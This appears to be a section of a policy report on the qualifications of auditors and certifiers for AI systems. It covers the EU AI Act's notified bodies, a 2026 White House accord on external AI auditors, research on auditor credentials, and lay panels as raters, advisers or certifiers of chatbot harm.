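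A subcontractor that does part of an assessment for a notified body has to meet the same requirements as the notified body. A firm that supplied a lay panel would probably count as a subcontractor, so it would have to show expertise in AI even if its raters had none.

Notified bodies can carry out their own tests when a provider's tests do not satisfy them. They must also take part in a coordination group, where they could compare how they judge similar systems, but the Act does not set a level of agreement they have to reach.

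Few systems would face this kind of assessment. The Act lists eight areas in which AI counts as high-risk, including recruitment and education. Providers assess their own systems in seven of these areas and may need a notified body only in the eighth, biometrics. When AI forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the bodies that already assess that product generally assess the AI too. Having many users does not by itself put a chatbot for the general public on the high-risk list.

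Most of these rules do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main deadline for the eight areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and other high-risk obligations to August 2028. The duties for the eight areas, such as risk management and human oversight, stay the same. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the law will take full effect in 2028. So there is little experience yet of how consistently notified bodies apply it.

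### The White House accord

In the United States, six leading AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors without any agreed way of vetting them. Their executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), each company should have four layers of protection:

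1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats
2. an internal team that checks these controls and sees that someone fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

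The external auditor therefore judges controls, and could do this thoroughly without checking whether a model's ordinary answers insult people or give bad medical advice, the kinds of harm a lay panel would mostly look for.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

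A company could thus hire its auditor a month before it has decided what standards its controls must meet. An early start may be sensible, since the auditor needs time to learn how the company works. But Desai warns of a conflict of interest if the auditor helps write the standards or design the controls, because it will later have to judge its own work.

Neither Mascellino nor Stan reports any competence requirement for the auditors. Desai says the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the accord has this gap regardless.

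Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, adds that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. The "market for lemons" problem applies to audits as well as AI systems, because buyers cannot judge the quality of either.

### Who counts as an auditor in research on AI?

Researchers who propose AI audits are often vague about who the auditors would be. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system works with its surroundings. Only 44.8% of the documents used the word "auditor", and most of those did not indicate the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Fewer than 5% of the documents, or at most two, referred to an established standard or certification.

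In about two-thirds of the documents, several kinds of people shared responsibility for the audit. Davis and colleagues see value in combining perspectives, but found that doing so often left it unclear who led the work and who was accountable for the result. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, largely because outsiders could not get the data or model access they needed. Developers took part in 46.6%, so many audits relied on people who had helped build the kind of system being audited.

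Users had a significant role in 39.7% of the documents, usually by reporting faults they had come across, as WeAudit's users did. Davis and colleagues describe these users as leading the audits, but they give the same percentage for users who took part in any significant way, so the share that users led may be smaller.

These figures describe research in a young field, not the practice of working certifiers. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The search took place in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, and excluded standards from ISO and from the engineers' association IEEE. A document can also describe a well-qualified assessor without using the word "auditor". The review is still good evidence that a certifier won't find a ready-made definition of a competent AI auditor in the research literature.

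### Proposals for vetting AI auditors

The most developed proposal for AI auditing, from Brundage and colleagues, adapts the usual chain of oversight. It would create an accreditation programme for auditors of leading AI companies, with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialties. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but its standards would need government approval. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

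The proposal also has rules to keep auditors independent, who would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between an AI company and an auditing job, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, because an auditor who depends on the company's fee has a reason to please it.

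Letting companies shop around for an auditor can distort certification even if every auditor is honest and competent. Suppose that auditors who use lay panels would measure one system's harm rate at 3.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between auditors, and that a system needs a rate of 3% or lower to pass. If the results follow a bell curve, an auditor chosen at random would pass the system about 31% of the time. A company that could try five auditors and keep the lowest result would pass about 84% of the time. Accrediting all five would not prevent this. A neutral body would have to assign the auditor, or every result would have to count.

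Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming those the company prefers, but under the accord, the companies set the minimum internal standards for their controls. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work well, but their employers could gain if such audits become common.

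A cheaper approach is to publish more about each audit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to go with an evaluation. It would cover who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods and access, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed their work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important details such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

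For a lay panel, the card's entry on the auditors could state where the raters came from, what training they had, how many the certifier dismissed and why, and what share of outputs each one flagged. It would not need their names. An expert reader could then notice, for instance, that all the raters came from one country or that the certifier had removed every dissenter. But disclosure only helps if someone reads the card and knows what to look for. An ordinary buyer may do neither, and a company could present a full card from a poor audit as a sign of quality.

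### Do credentials improve judgment?

Credentials in older fields usually require study, an examination and supervised experience, but it is harder to show that these requirements improve auditors' judgments. The clearest evidence comes from financial auditing, where researchers have compared auditors who faced different rules.

American states began at different times to require 150 hours of college credit for an accountant's licence, about a year more than an ordinary degree. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022), the economist John Barrios used these differences in timing to measure the effect of the extra study. Fewer people entered the profession, but those who had met the new requirement did no better on measures of quality drawn from their later careers. Careers are an indirect measure of judgment, so the study may have missed some benefits of the extra year. Its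 results are still a reason not to assume that a longer course produces better auditors.

The evidence for inspecting auditors is stronger. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

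More warnings can mean that auditors became stricter rather than more accurate, just as feedback can change how many posts raters flag without making them agree much more. The drop in manipulated earnings suggests a real improvement, although countries that admit inspectors may also differ from others in other ways. Brundage proposes both re-examining AI auditors' work and certifying the auditors, and this evidence favours re-examination.

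Qualified auditors also disagree. Robert Ashton's *An Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgements* (1974) had 63 auditors rate the strength of payroll controls in 32 invented cases. Two auditors' ratings correlated at about 0.7 on average. When the auditors rated cases again some weeks later, their new and old ratings correlated at about 0.8. This is good consistency for a matter of judgment, but the auditors all had the same few facts about each case. The correlations also don't show whether some auditors were consistently harsher than others.

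Aviation has stricter entry rules for auditors, though the evidence is less direct. Davis and colleagues note that third-party auditors under the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification regime must complete training in AS9100, the aerospace industry's quality management standard. They contrast this with AI, where over half of the documents they reviewed named no auditor.

The same review opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. One cause was an update to the aircraft's control software that had not been adequately reviewed. Such accidents are rare in aviation, so these two don't prove that auditor training is useless. But the training may not be the reason accidents are rare, because regulators also control how manufacturers design aircraft, how airlines maintain them and how pilots learn to fly them.

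None of this research tested people who judge harmful text, but it suggests that certifiers should be wary of treating a rater's certificate or an auditor's degree as evidence of consistent verdicts. Having a second person or panel judge some of the same outputs would test consistency more directly, and would be much cheaper with chatbot answers than with a company's accounts.

### A lay panel as a supervised instrument

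A lay panel would fit most easily into the existing certification chain as a measuring instrument that a certifier supervises. The panel's members would rate outputs and would not need an auditor's qualifications. The certifier would choose the outputs, set the pass mark, make the decision and answer for it. An accreditation body would then examine how the organisation running the panel recruits and instructs raters, deals with careless ones and calculates the harm rate.

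The rules for laboratories suit certification by lay panels better than the rules for auditors do, because they involve comparing results. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Laboratories often do this through a proficiency test, in which several of them measure the same sample. Certifiers that use lay panels could do the same by having their panels judge a shared set of AI outputs.

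The shared set would have to be large. Suppose a good panel wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and a poor one 3%, and the accreditation body allows at most four flags on 200 harmless outputs. The poor panel would pass 28% of the time, and the good one would fail about 5% of the time. With 1,000 harmless outputs and a limit of 18 flags, each error would occur only about 1% of the time. The set would also have to stay secret, since a certifier that knew the outputs could coach its raters.

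Olive oil grading is a precedent for certification that depends on a human panel. Under the International Olive Council's method, which European Union rules adopt, 8 to 12 trained tasters each score an oil's defects and its fruitiness. To qualify as extra virgin, an oil must have a median defect score of zero and a median fruitiness score above zero, and it must also pass chemical tests. To limit disagreement, the method requires that the robust coefficient of variation, a measure of the spread in the tasters' scores for the deciding qualities, not exceed 20%.

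European rules have also allowed a producer to ask for assessments by two other approved panels if an official panel does not confirm the grade on the label. The olive oil scheme therefore has a limit on disagreement within a panel and a set procedure for consulting another one, both of which the main AI rules lack.

Judging harm is only partly comparable to tasting. Tasters train on samples with known defects, such as rancid oil, and chemists can often confirm the defect. Some harmful outputs can be checked against a similar reference, such as the correct dose of a drug, but an insult cannot. Tasters also learn to report defects whether or not they dislike them, and a harm panel that worked this way would no longer represent public opinion.

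### A lay panel as an advisory body

Lay people could instead advise the certifier, without rating the outputs that decide certification. They might help define harm, suggest subjects to test, or comment on outputs that specialists disagreed about. Certification already has a place for such advice. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires a mechanism for safeguarding the certifier's impartiality. This mechanism must balance the interests concerned, and its members can include consumer organisations. A certifier could add people affected by AI systems, although the standard does not require this.

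Low agreement matters much less when panels advise the certifier. If one panel worries about advice to teenagers and another about insults to immigrants, the certifier can test both. The panels do not have to produce a reproducible number, and their members can contribute first-hand knowledge that would disappear in an average.

A certifier can ignore an advisory panel, and a company might then advertise that the public had been consulted even though the advice changed nothing. The certifier could reduce this risk by publishing the panel's advice beside its own response to each point, and by letting the panel see the certificate's wording before it is final. An outside body would also have to choose the members, or at least approve how the certifier chose them, because a certifier that depends on companies' fees has a reason to prefer an agreeable panel.

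### A lay panel as the certifier

A lay panel that meets once and then disbands does not fit the usual accreditation chain, because a certifier has to keep records, hear complaints and appeals, check the system again after it changes, and withdraw the certificate if necessary. A permanent organisation would have to do this work, and an accreditation body would assess that organisation. The panel could still decide whether to issue the certificate, but only if the organisation promised to follow its verdict.

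In courts, jurors give the verdict, but trained, permanent officials decide what evidence they see, explain the law and handle appeals. A certifier using a panel of non-experts would need similar arrangements, and its staff could influence the result by choosing which AI outputs the panel sees. An accreditation body would have to check that choice as carefully as the panel's deliberations.

The organisation would also have to show that its decision-makers were competent. If a certificate covered whether most people find a system's answers offensive, the organisation could argue that members of the public who have read the rules are the right judges. It could not make that argument for drug doses or instructions for making a poison, so a lay certifier would have to limit its certificate to harms that lay people can judge or accept specialists' findings on the rest.

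Appeals would be the hardest part. A company that fails could point to a similar system that another panel passed, and the certifier would have to explain the difference. Specialists can give reasons that a reviewer can examine, but a lay panel that votes in secret may have no shared reasons to give. If the certifier convenes a new panel for the appeal, the company may simply get a different draw of jurors.
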